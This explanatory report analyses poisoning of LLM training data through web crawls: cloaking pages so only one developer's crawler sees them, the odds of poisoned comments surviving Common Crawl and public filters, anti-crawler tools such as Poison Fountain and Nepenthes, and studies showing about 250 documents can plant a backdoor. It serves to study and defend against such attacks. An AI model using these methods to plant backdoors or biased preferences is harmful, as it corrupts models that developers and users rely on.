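In both cases the attacker's certainty came from public information, either a list that fixed which addresses users would request or a schedule that fixed when. Common Crawl gives an attacker less information than either. Its calendar is regular, but it publishes its index only after a crawl. It also divides the pages into 100 batches and shuffles the addresses within them. If a malicious edit to a forum page lasts for an hour, and CCBot will visit the page at a random point in a 14-day crawl, the chance that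 the visit falls within that hour is one in 336, even before allowing for the possibility that CCBot skips the page. The owner of the motoring site can leave the text in place for months, so they do not need the schedule.

Carlini and colleagues still regard the archive as harder to defend than Wikipedia. It has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators, and a web page can legitimately change beyond recognition from one month to the next. They suggest trusting only content that appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites, but they left the details to later work.

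### Poison that reached the archive

Zhang and colleagues looked for poisoned data in Common Crawl because they could check exactly what it had stored. They studied software that opponents of AI companies run to harm or hinder crawlers. Poison Fountain serves text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes is a tarpit, an endless maze of linked, generated pages meant mainly to waste a crawler's time.

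They collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit posts and comments and kept eight that people had disclosed as public sources of generated content. They searched the index for each address and downloaded every archived page to check whether it contained the software's output. The table gives the results for the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents | Explanation |
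|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 | Almost every address has its own text |
| Tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 | Many addresses share a small pool of pages |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 | The service writes a new text for every request |
| Site that blocks AI crawlers | 0 | 0 | CCBot received none of the content |
| Site that builds its content in the browser | 0 | 0 | Common Crawl stored the page without it |
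| Site that returned only rate-limit messages | 0 | 0 | The server told visitors to slow down |
| Site that served ordinary blog pages | 0 | 0 | The pages held no generated text |
| Independent site using Poison Fountain | 0 | 0 | Common Crawl has no record of it |
| Total | 704 | 564 | |

The tools' developers run all three sources that Common Crawl captured. They had publicised their work, which tends to attract links, and their sites exist to be crawled. An ordinary publisher is more like the operator of the independent Poison Fountain site, which CCBot never recorded. One site is too few to estimate the odds of capture, but it gives no reason to expect the Nepenthes maze's 511 captures to be typical.

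The total excludes a larger group of 4,353 distinct documents of generated text, which came from two websites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. The researchers found them in the archive but left them out because no post in their data had disclosed the sites' addresses. If they are added, Iocaine accounts for 88.5 per cent of all the documents found. There may be other such sites, since the method could find only those that somebody had mentioned.

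Pages in the archive do not necessarily end up in training data, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb. Of the three captured sources, only the Nepenthes maze had entered the archive early enough to be included, with 53 pages captured in four crawls during 2025. The researchers scanned the parts of FineWeb that came from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. Its text reads like English but makes no sense, with the Red Sox, an American baseball team, apparently playing against the Dutch. FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. The page's timestamp matched the Common Crawl record to the second, which indicates that both copies came from the same visit.

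The two crawls held 36 pages from the maze, so about one in 36 got through, close to the rate at which such pages passed the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. One page of nonsense is very unlikely to change a model, and the researchers did not train one to test this. The finding matters because they traced an identifiable document from a private individual's server to a corpus that other people train on.

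### One stored copy for every developer

CCBot's request doesn't indicate whether OpenAI, Anthropic or a university will read the stored copy of the motoring page, and all of them receive the same copy. The page's author therefore can't use Common Crawl to target only one company.

Common Crawl describes its archive files as immutable once written, so a page captured in 2025 remains available to developers who train in 2028, even if its author deletes it the next day. A forum owner who blocks CCBot today keeps new comments from every user of the archive, which blocking GPTBot alone would not do, but comments already captured stay in the archive. Older captures pose somewhat less risk, since Nagel observed that users generally prefer recent crawls.

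An attacker can confirm more with Common Crawl than with a company's private crawl, but for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 they can confirm only that the archive captured their page. They would know that the page was available to the developer, but could only guess whether it was used in training.

Defenders can use the same index. Anyone who suspects the motoring site can list its pages in the archive, read them and warn every developer, and the records would show when CCBot collected the text and from which server. This evidence stays public for years, which is a risk for an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed. But it's much harder to find poison without a lead. Zhang and colleagues tried searching for the distinctive errors in 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, but each error they had confirmed by hand occurred only once, so looking for it elsewhere could lead back only to the document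 it came from. They had to rely on addresses that people had posted, and an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed would not post any.

Even after a poisoned page is found, each developer who downloaded the crawl, or a corpus made from it, would have to delete the page from their own copy. A model already trained on the page would keep whatever it had learned from it.

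## Aiming poison at one developer

Every developer that trains on Common Crawl receives the same stored copy of a page. GPTBot's copy goes only to OpenAI, and GPTBot identifies itself in its request, so a site owner can send it a page that nobody else sees.

### Showing one crawler a different page

Selective serving means showing visitors different page content depending on who they appear to be. Search marketers call it cloaking when the aim is to deceive. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI systems that browse the web for their users, describes two common techniques. A server can read the user-agent string and send a special page to a search engine's crawler, for example, or it can compare the visitor's IP address with a list of known addresses. Fraudsters use address lists to show harmless pages to security companies and malicious ones to people at home. Selective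 serving also has honest uses, such as the experiment in which Seiden and colleagues traced chatbots' sources.

Who can discover the deception depends on whether the server identifies crawlers by name or by IP address. Suppose the motoring site's owner shows the Citroën recommendations to any visitor that sends the name GPTBot and an ordinary car review to everyone else. Anyone who sends that name will see the recommendations. If the owner checks for OpenAI's published IP addresses instead, an outsider who sends the name gets the ordinary review. Only OpenAI receives the poison, and nothing on the page suggests that other visitors see something else.

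The address lists that protect site owners from impostors also help attackers. A newspaper can use Anthropic's list to confirm that ClaudeBot is genuine before letting it in, and an attacker can use the same list to hide a page from everyone except Anthropic. Search Engine Journal could not verify an official list for Meta-ExternalAgent. Without such a list, a page aimed at Meta would also be visible to anyone who used the crawler's name.

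A developer can't solve this by hiding its crawler's name, because website owners need the name to block the crawler, and many do. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.1 per cent fully blocked ClaudeBot. If the developer kept the name but stopped publishing the crawler's IP addresses, it would be easier to catch sites that serve the crawler different pages, but owners could no longer tell the real crawler from an impostor.

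An attacker can sometimes target one developer with a single version of a page. The motoring site could use its robots.txt file to admit GPTBot and refuse every other crawler, while showing GPTBot and human visitors the same recommendations. Other developers that respect the file would not collect the page. Licensing deals produce the same situation without anyone intending harm. The 2025 study found websites, particularly news outlets, that disallowed the popular AI crawlers except one, because they had an agreement with its operator. A stranger's comment beneath an article on such a site might reach only the licensed developer, and the stranger would need no control over the server. Most pages don't take comments, which limits this route. Graf and colleagues detected a comment system on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025.

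### Who receives which version

The table compares three ways of serving the motoring page to four kinds of developer, one per column. It assumes that every crawler visits the page, that the text gets through each developer's filters, and that the owner recognises crawlers by address.

| Who is shown the poison | Developer uses only its own declared crawler | Developer uses only Common Crawl | Developer uses both | Developer uses undisclosed collection |
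|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every visitor | Gets the poison. Any visitor or archive user could notice. | Gets the poison. Any visitor or archive user could notice. | Gets the poison by both routes. Any visitor or archive user could notice. | Gets the poison. Any visitor or archive user could notice. |
| Only this developer's declared crawler | Gets the poison, and nobody else does. Only the developer could notice, and it has no second copy to compare. | Gets the ordinary page, because it has no crawler of its own. There is no poison to notice. | Gets the poison from its crawler and the ordinary page from the archive. Only the developer could notice, by comparing the two. | Gets the ordinary page, because it has no declared crawler. There is no poison to notice. |
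| Only CCBot | Gets the ordinary page. Archive users could notice. | Gets the poison, as does every other user of the archive. Any of them could notice. | Gets the poison from the archive and the ordinary page from its crawler. The developer could compare them, and archive users could notice. | Gets the ordinary page, unless a supplier also draws on the archive. Archive users could notice. |

To target one developer, an attacker has to serve the poisoned page only to that company's crawler. Such a page is also the hardest to detect. A developer that uses only its own crawler has just the poisoned copy, which looks like an ordinary enthusiast's page. A developer that also uses Common Crawl may already have the ordinary review, and would only need to compare the two copies to detect the attack.

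Showing the poison only to CCBot hides it from the site's readers but puts it in a public archive for years. An attacker might accept that exposure if regular readers were the most likely to complain. But anyone who compared the archived copy with the live page would see the difference.

Real companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fit more than one column. A page shown only to GPTBot still reaches OpenAI, even if the company also collects data in other ways.

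### Google's search crawler

A site can single out Googlebot as easily as GPTBot, because Googlebot identifies itself and Google publishes a way to verify it. But the site can't target only Gemini's training, because the same visit also collects pages for Google's search engine. The Google-Extended token doesn't help, because no crawler fetches pages under that name.

This exposes the attacker to search penalties. Google's spam policies define cloaking as showing search engines something different from what people see, in order to influence rankings and deceive visitors. One example is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and visitors a page about discount drugs. The policies allow some differences, such as a newspaper letting Googlebot read a paywalled article, provided that Google sees what a subscriber would see.

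The motoring site's owner wants to influence a model and may not care about search rankings, so on a narrow reading the recommendations might fall outside Google's definition of cloaking. That defence is weak, because Google also treats attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine as spam, and it reserves the right to act against spam practices its policies don't list. Its automated systems and human reviewers can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results.

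How much Google's penalty deters an attacker depends on what the site earns from search. According to Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor that Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. A car dealer could therefore lose customers by deceiving Googlebot but would lose almost nothing by deceiving ClaudeBot. This imbalance probably also explains much of why nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Google's penalty would do little to deter someone who sets up a new site purely to spread poison, because the site has no search traffic to lose.

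Text shown only to Googlebot may also reach other companies. The chatbots that Seiden and colleagues tested often used search engines' copies of web pages for live answers, and a company could also train on those copies.

### Collectors that look like ordinary visitors

Selective serving fails against a collector that the server can't recognise. If a supplier fetches the motoring page from an unfamiliar address and identifies itself as a browser, it receives the ordinary review. This helps the developer only when the page has two versions. If the owner shows the recommendations to everyone, the supplier collects them too.

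Servers can sometimes tell that a visitor is a program without knowing whose it is. Marcus Butler wrote Quixotic, a tool that feeds crawlers scrambled text. In a comment on *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, he said that current AI bots switch to a believable browser identity when a site blocks them, and that many send only one or two requests from each of a large range of addresses. Butler concluded that a single web server has little evidence for detecting these bots, and that a company such as Cloudflare, which sees traffic to many sites, is better placed to do so.

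Even good detection of this kind would not let an attacker single out one developer. The attacker would learn that a visitor was probably automated, but not whether it belonged to OpenAI, a data supplier, a price-comparison service or a university. Showing the poison to all suspected programs would hide it from human readers but deliver it to an unknown mixture of companies. The result would resemble the CCBot-only page, except that the attacker would not be certain who had received the poison.

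### How poison spreads beyond its target

A page aimed at one developer can still reach others, for example when another site copies it. Many sites republish other people's text, and Google's spam policies have a category for the practice. Copying is much more likely to spread the poison to other developers when every visitor sees it. If only GPTBot sees it, a copier takes the ordinary review, and the recommendations could leak only through OpenAI.

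If OpenAI also uses GPTBot's copy for search, as it says it may on sites that admit both GPTBot and its search crawler, the recommendations might appear in a ChatGPT search answer with a link to the motoring site. A user who followed the link would find a review that didn't match the answer, and could save or report both versions. The site's owner can avoid this by refusing the search crawler in robots.txt, as many sites do for ordinary reasons.

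Purchased data makes it harder to be sure that poison reaches only one developer. A supplier that sells the same collection to several developers passes on whatever its crawler received. The crawler would not have received a page served only to GPTBot, but it would have received one served to all visitors or to every visitor suspected of being a bot. The attacker can't see these sales, so can't know which developers received the text.

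A model's output could also spread poison to other companies' models. If OpenAI's model learned to prefer Citroën, its users might publish articles it wrote that favor the brand, and other companies' crawlers might collect them. The effect on those companies' models would probably be weaker, because the articles would be a small part of everything written about cars. A backdoor would be even less likely to spread this way, because few prompts would contain its cue, so most of the model's published output would be unaffected.

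### Tools that answer crawlers with generated text

Site owners already use selective serving against AI crawlers, mostly to protest or to protect their servers. The best-known tools send generated text to visitors that match the owner's rules for crawlers and the normal site to everyone else. Zhang and colleagues compared three of these tools.

Poison Fountain is the most hostile of these projects. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) quotes a statement from the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The statement presents this as a response to a threat to humanity. Landymore also reports that a source told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies, but nobody appears to have confirmed this claim.

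The project runs a central service that writes new text or code for each request. Landymore describes website owners hiding links to the service in their pages, so every visitor gets the same page and crawlers have to follow the links to reach the text. Zhang and colleagues describe a more selective arrangement, in which a participating site passes a crawler's request to the service and returns the result as if it were the site's own page. The service answers requests from anyone, so its text isn't secret even if a participating site shows it only to crawlers.

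Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and 98 per cent were unique. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 219, or 68 per cent. One fluent sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. Other responses contained code that ran the wrong way round or misused real software libraries. Many were written in the style of technical documentation.

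One developer appears to keep the project going. This person created its Reddit forum in February 2026, wrote more than half of the posts whose author was known, and announced 11 new versions of the generator by June. Each update changed what participating sites sent to crawlers, without their owners having to do anything. The number of participating sites is hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues' wider survey of Reddit found 57 discussions in which someone claimed to have deployed an anti-AI tool of any kind.

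Nepenthes and Iocaine, both released in January 2025, are tarpits, meant mainly to use up a crawler's resources. A website's owner places Nepenthes under one part of the site, where it slowly serves a maze of pages. It builds sentences from the word patterns of an existing text, so they look plausible but make no sense together. Iocaine sits in front of a website and intercepts requests that match its rules. Its pages consist of word strings, titles and links, with no article.

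Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on a crawler by running Iocaine on their own machine beside a finite site with similar pages. Their crawler finished the finite site after 395 requests. In the Iocaine maze it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and it had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A developer can prevent this waste by capping the number of pages its crawler takes from one site, which would also limit how much nonsense it stores.

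Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in March 2025 and available to free customers too, applies the idea on a much larger scale. When Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling, it links the crawler to a series of convincing AI-written pages, partly because blocking it would alert its operator. According to a report that Schneier quotes, Cloudflare bases the pages on real facts from subjects such as biology, physics and mathematics to avoid spreading misinformation, but nobody has shown whether this works.

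By Cloudflare's account, AI Labyrinth uses selective serving but does not poison data. A developer that trained on its pages would get correct statements about cells or triangles on a website about something else. A website owner who switches it on also gives up some control, since Cloudflare decides which visitors are sent to those pages. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article about such tools, names the Associated Press and the magazine publisher Condé Nast among AI Labyrinth's users.

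None of the four tools is designed to harm a particular company. A site owner could limit Poison Fountain, Nepenthes or Iocaine to a single crawler, but owners usually target AI crawlers in general. Common Crawl has archived output from all three, so any developer that uses the archive can receive it.

### No known effect on a named developer's model

No public evidence shows that any of these tools has changed a named developer's model. Zhang and colleagues traced one Nepenthes page into FineWeb, but outsiders can't repeat that search in the private collections of OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Rambler, OpenAI is one of the few companies to acknowledge that its bots encounter poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show whether any succeeded. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that companies' filtering and review make commercial systems much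 harder to poison than the movement hopes.

Several widely reported successes relied on a chatbot looking up a page while answering, rather than training on it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. No developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model that quickly. The journalist also served the article to every visitor, so the case involved no selective serving.

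In June 2026, AI-written results on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from J.D. Vance. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames a system that combined its sources badly and a Reddit group that posts invented stories for AI to absorb. DuckDuckGo uses models from several companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but the false story came through search results, so it isn't evidence of what those models learned in training.

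A demonstration by the security company SPLX comes closer to selective serving. In *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), its researchers built websites that showed one page to ordinary browsers and another to AI tools, including OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The tools based their answers on the pages made for them. This shows that a company's software will use a page made specially for it, at least when reading on a user's behalf, but SPLX did not test training.

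The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders would find a successful attack on one developer unusually hard to spot. Florian Tramèr, who worked with Carlini on the dataset attacks, told IEEE Spectrum that there might not yet be a big enough incentive for such attacks. He expected advertising to provide one, and the motoring page is an advertisement of that kind.

### Checks that compare copies

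Selective serving requires at least two versions of a page, and a developer can exploit this by obtaining another copy and comparing the two.

The developer could refetch a sample of pages from an unpublished IP address, using software that looks like an ordinary browser. If GPTBot received Citroën recommendations but the second visit returns a balanced review, somebody should look at the site. Even a small sample has a fair chance of including poison. If an attacker gets 250 pages into the collection and the developer rechecks one page in 1,000 at random, the chance of rechecking at least one of them is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Rechecking one page in 100 raises the chance to about 92 per cent.

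Recognising the poisoned page among the other mismatches is harder. A one-in-100 sample from a billion pages contains 10 million. If 5 per cent of those differed for innocent reasons, the developer would have 500,000 mismatches, with two or three poisoned pages among them. Innocent differences are common because pages change between visits and sites adapt them to the visitor's location and language. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of how automated crawls differ from human browsing, cites earlier research showing that common browser-automation software changes what websites send. Adobe and Scrunch also have products that help businesses give people and bots different content, according to Conductor, a search-marketing company. A developer could reduce the work by looking for sites where many pages differ in the same direction, such as 40 reviews that praise Citroën only in the versions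 sent to GPTBot.

Some sites will also block the second visitor. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested four browser configurations on 10,000 websites and found that sites blocked 7 to 15 per cent of visits, depending on the configuration. Bot detection caused 82 per cent of the blocking. The blocking rate depended on which company delivered and protected the site, and the site's popularity made little difference. A developer that rechecked a broad sample would therefore keep missing sites behind the same providers. The study predicts that blocking will increase as providers respond to AI scraping.

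This check also requires the developer to visit sites under a false identity, which site owners resent. The developer could respect owners' refusals by checking only pages that its declared crawler had permission to fetch. Owners still couldn't recognise the visits in their logs, though, and a company that had promised to crawl openly would have to explain the exception.

Comparing the developer's copy of a page with Common Crawl's avoids the disguise because it needs no further visit to the site. The comparison can expose poison meant only for GPTBot or only for CCBot. An attacker could defeat it by showing both crawlers the same recommendations, but could then no longer target one developer and would lose much of the secrecy, because the poison would be in a public archive and available to every developer that uses it.

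However, many pages have no Common Crawl copy to compare. Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web, and some sites admit GPTBot but block CCBot. An attacker can do the same, and the block would look like any other publisher's objection to being archived. Where both copies exist, they may differ because they date from different months or because a multilingual site sent the two crawlers different languages. A developer without its own crawler has only the Common Crawl copy, but it can compare that copy with the live page.

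A developer can also compare snapshots of the same page over time. This works best when the poison arrives late, such as when a vandal edits an established page or a new owner takes over a lapsed domain. If a gardening site has published similar articles for ten years and suddenly fills with praise for one car maker, the change is a warning sign. Comparing several snapshots can also catch an edit that lasted only a few hours, since the text before and after it will match.

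The method fails if the motoring page already contained the recommendations when it was first captured. It also produces many false alarms because ordinary content changes so much, as Carlini and colleagues found with images. Common Crawl seldom returns to most addresses, so many pages have only one snapshot.

Fingerprints help to detect altered images, but they are of little use for recognising Poison Fountain's text because almost every response is new. Zhang and colleagues instead traced the service's output through crawl records. A developer can do the same with its own records by looking up which sites supplied a suspicious page and examining everything else it collected from them.

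If the motoring site's owner shows the Citroën recommendations to every visitor and never changes them, all the copies will match. The developer would then have to judge the text itself, and a sincere recommendation of Citroën looks much the same as one written to deceive.

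## What unknown filtering does to an attacker's odds

Even if every stored copy of the motoring page matches, the page still has to pass filters its author has never seen. Outsiders can't measure how much text OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters let through, so researchers have tested public pipelines instead. Text that one of these pipelines usually keeps can have almost no chance of getting through another.

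### From a comment to the training data

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for a comment that a stranger posts under someone else's article. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability covers only the pages that passed the stage before. The first is the 3.4 per cent of Common Crawl pages on which the researchers found a comment system. For the second, they worked on stored copies so as not to affect real sites, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers averaging about 38 words. The extraction software used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9 per cent of them. (Graf and colleagues call this stage capture, although it begins after a crawler has stored the page.)

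For the third probability, the researchers ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what remained, so 5.5 per cent of the pages passed all three. The filters judge whole documents, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 per cent passed, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

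Multiplying 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.13 per cent, or roughly one page in 750. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the difference has little effect on what follows.

An attacker who needs *n* poisoned documents in the final data, and whose attempts each succeed with probability *p*, must make *n/p* attempts on average. For 250 documents that is 250/0.00134, or about 186,000. HALFLIFE counts every kind of Common Crawl page as an attempt, including the 96.6 per cent that have no comment system. An attacker who tried 186,000 pages would find comment systems on about 6,300 of them, and about one in 25 of the comments posted there would reach the training data.

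The figure of 186,000 attempts is an average, so an attacker who stopped there would fall short of 250 pages about half the time. If each page passed or failed filtering independently, about 11 per cent more attempts would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent. In practice the outcomes are linked, since one blocklist entry can remove a whole site. Even so, this randomness matters much less than not knowing *p*.

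The true odds could be worse, because not every page with comment software lets strangers post. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, accepted them without an account. This share is only a rough guide, because the count doesn't match the main analysis, which covered only 181,857 pages with or without comments. If the share held in the main analysis too, an attacker unwilling to open accounts would have to go through about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. Moderators and spam filters would then delete some of these, but the researchers couldn't measure how many without posting on real sites. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing pages in English, since the language filter causes many of the losses.

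The estimate also starts with pages that Common Crawl already holds, so it leaves out the chance *c* that Common Crawl or a company's own crawler stores the page while the comment is up. With *c* included, the attacker needs *n/(c × p)* attempts. If *c* were 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attacker would need 1.86 million pages instead of 186,000.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment system, or about 73 million pages in the August 2026 crawl. Their figure is a share of unfiltered pages, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of filtered documents. Because the filters discard most pages, the surviving comments from an attacker on that scale would make up more than 0.13 per cent of the finished corpus.

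### How many documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

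The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 72.

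Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. The attack aimed to make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this attack could be well below 250.

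They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned the fine-tuning stage, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

The popular version of this result, "250 documents can poison any model", leaves out its limits. Gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as a policy for leaking data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In an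 appendix, they report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training.

Harder behaviours seem to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that operate a computer through typed commands, and planted a backdoor that made them issue a command of the attacker's choosing. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. At that dose, one version of the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0 per cent of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent. The low-dose results are noisy, since Hu and colleagues trained each of those models only once and 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500. But even 2,500 documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, left only a very weak backdoor.

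At the odds Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need about 370 million pages, more than a sixth of a monthly Common Crawl, to get 500,000 documents into the training data. The same calculation gave 186,000 pages for the gibberish backdoor, so the number of pages needed differs about 2,000-fold depending on the kind of behaviour the attacker wants.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison lowers a model's general quality. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows *Cε^a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the tokens and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because general quality can depend on the share of poison while a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents.

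*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, depending on the clean data. In one test, the poison made a model answer in German when the clean examples were number sequences, but had no effect when they were all general instructions. Pretraining may work differently.

An advertiser with a motoring page needs no trigger phrase, so the relevant number is the amount of praise for Citroën needed to shift a model's preference. Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares of the tokens, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the doses can be converted into amounts. The 65-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.01 per cent was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent on about 280,000. Before post-training, preference for the promoted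 brand rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, although the larger was trained on 11 times as much clean text. Across all 15 combinations of size and dose, the shift grows fairly steadily with the amount of poison and levels off at around 20 points. This fits what Souly and colleagues found for a quite different kind of attack.

If a 38-word comment is about 50 tokens, an attacker would need about 5,600 comments in the final data to reach 280,000 tokens. At one success in 25, the attacker would have to post about 140,000. The calculation for 250 documents gave only 6,300 comments, but it combined an *n* from gibberish documents averaging 1,680 tokens with a *p* from fluent comments of about 38 words. Neither study tested whether 250 such comments could plant a backdoor.

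### The same text in different pipelines

Graf and colleagues used one set of filters. Zhang and colleagues ran the same material, including text they collected from Poison Fountain, through their reconstructions of several pipelines. C4's rules kept 50.8 per cent of the Poison Fountain text, FineWeb's kept 13.0 per cent and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1 per cent.

The table shows how this affects an attacker who wants 250 documents, the number from the gibberish experiment, to survive filtering. It covers only documents that have already reached the pipeline, so it leaves out the odds that a crawler captures a document in the first place.

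| | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Poison Fountain text that survives | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Documents needed for 250 to survive | 492 | 1,923 | 250,000 |
| Survivors if the attacker supplies 492 | 250 | 64 | 0 or 1 |
| Survivors if the attacker supplies 1,923 | 977 | 250 | 2 |
| Survivors if the attacker supplies 250,000 | 127,000 | 32,500 | 250 |

An attacker who knew that the target used C4's rules would need only 492 documents. One who didn't know the pipeline would need about 500 times as many to be sure of success under any of the three pipelines. That would take more effort and raise the risk of detection, because a C4-style corpus would then contain 127,000 poisoned documents.

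An attacker who plans for the average survival rate would probably miss the target. If the three pipelines seem equally likely, the average is 21.3 per cent, so the attacker would plant 1,174 documents. About 150 of these would survive FineWeb's rules and one would survive DCLM-baseline's, so the attack would reach its target only if the developer used C4's. An attacker willing to fail one time in three could plant 1,923 documents, enough for FineWeb's rules, and ignore DCLM-baseline.

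The 250,000 is the least reliable number in the table. It assumes that 0.1 per cent of poisoned documents survive filtering, a rate based on a single survivor among the 968 Poison Fountain texts that Zhang and colleagues ran through the text filters. With only one survivor, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

DCLM-baseline rejects most text, poisoned or not. It kept only 0.2 per cent of a raw sample of Common Crawl pages and 1.2 per cent of documents already in FineWeb. Poison Fountain text survived the other two pipelines more often than the raw pages did. C4's rules kept 15.3 per cent of the raw pages and FineWeb's kept 8.7 per cent. Only 28.1 per cent of the raw pages were in English, which explains much of the gap. If only English pages can survive, an English page such as the motoring one has about a 54 per cent chance under C4's rules, 31 per cent under FineWeb's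 and less than 1 per cent under DCLM-baseline's.

Filtering rules that are lenient on one kind of text aren't necessarily lenient on another. C4's rules were the most lenient on Poison Fountain. But for pages that the researchers generated with Nepenthes from web text, FineWeb's rules were the most lenient, passing 6.7 per cent against 3.6 per cent for C4 and 2.0 per cent for DCLM-baseline. FineWeb's rules passed 3.0 per cent of pages from the real Nepenthes maze in the archive, while each of the others passed about 6 per cent.

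For code, the uncertainty almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues applied the filters of StarCoder2, an openly documented pipeline for code, and 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code survived, against 95.0 per cent of raw code from the hosting site GitHub. An attacker would need 267 files for 250 to survive, 17 more than with no filter. The filters also did little to remove defects. In a hand-checked sample, 66.5 per cent of the code had defects before filtering, and 65.2 per cent of what remained did afterwards. However, this was the only code pipeline tested, and the result applies only if somebody uploads the code to public repositories, since StarCoder2 doesn't collect code from ordinary web pages.

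None of the text pipelines removed Poison Fountain's text for being false. Most of the losses came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. Much of the text imitates technical manuals, which are full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Used alone, DCLM-baseline's quality classifier passed 42.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain texts, against 11.2 per cent of real English web pages, evidently because it scores the technical style highly. In tests of three poisoning attacks from earlier research, the pipelines kept poisoned and clean versions of the same documents at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

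### Whether the public filters help an attacker

If filtering depends on a text's form, an attacker who can run the filters might be able to adjust the text until it passes. Graf and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, goals of three kinds: spreading false claims, defaming public figures and confusing a model about who made it. GPT-4.1 wrote a comment for each goal. The researchers inserted each comment into a simulated page, ran the page through extraction and the public filters, then told the model the result and asked for an improved version. The share of comments that survived did not increase significantly over repeated rounds.

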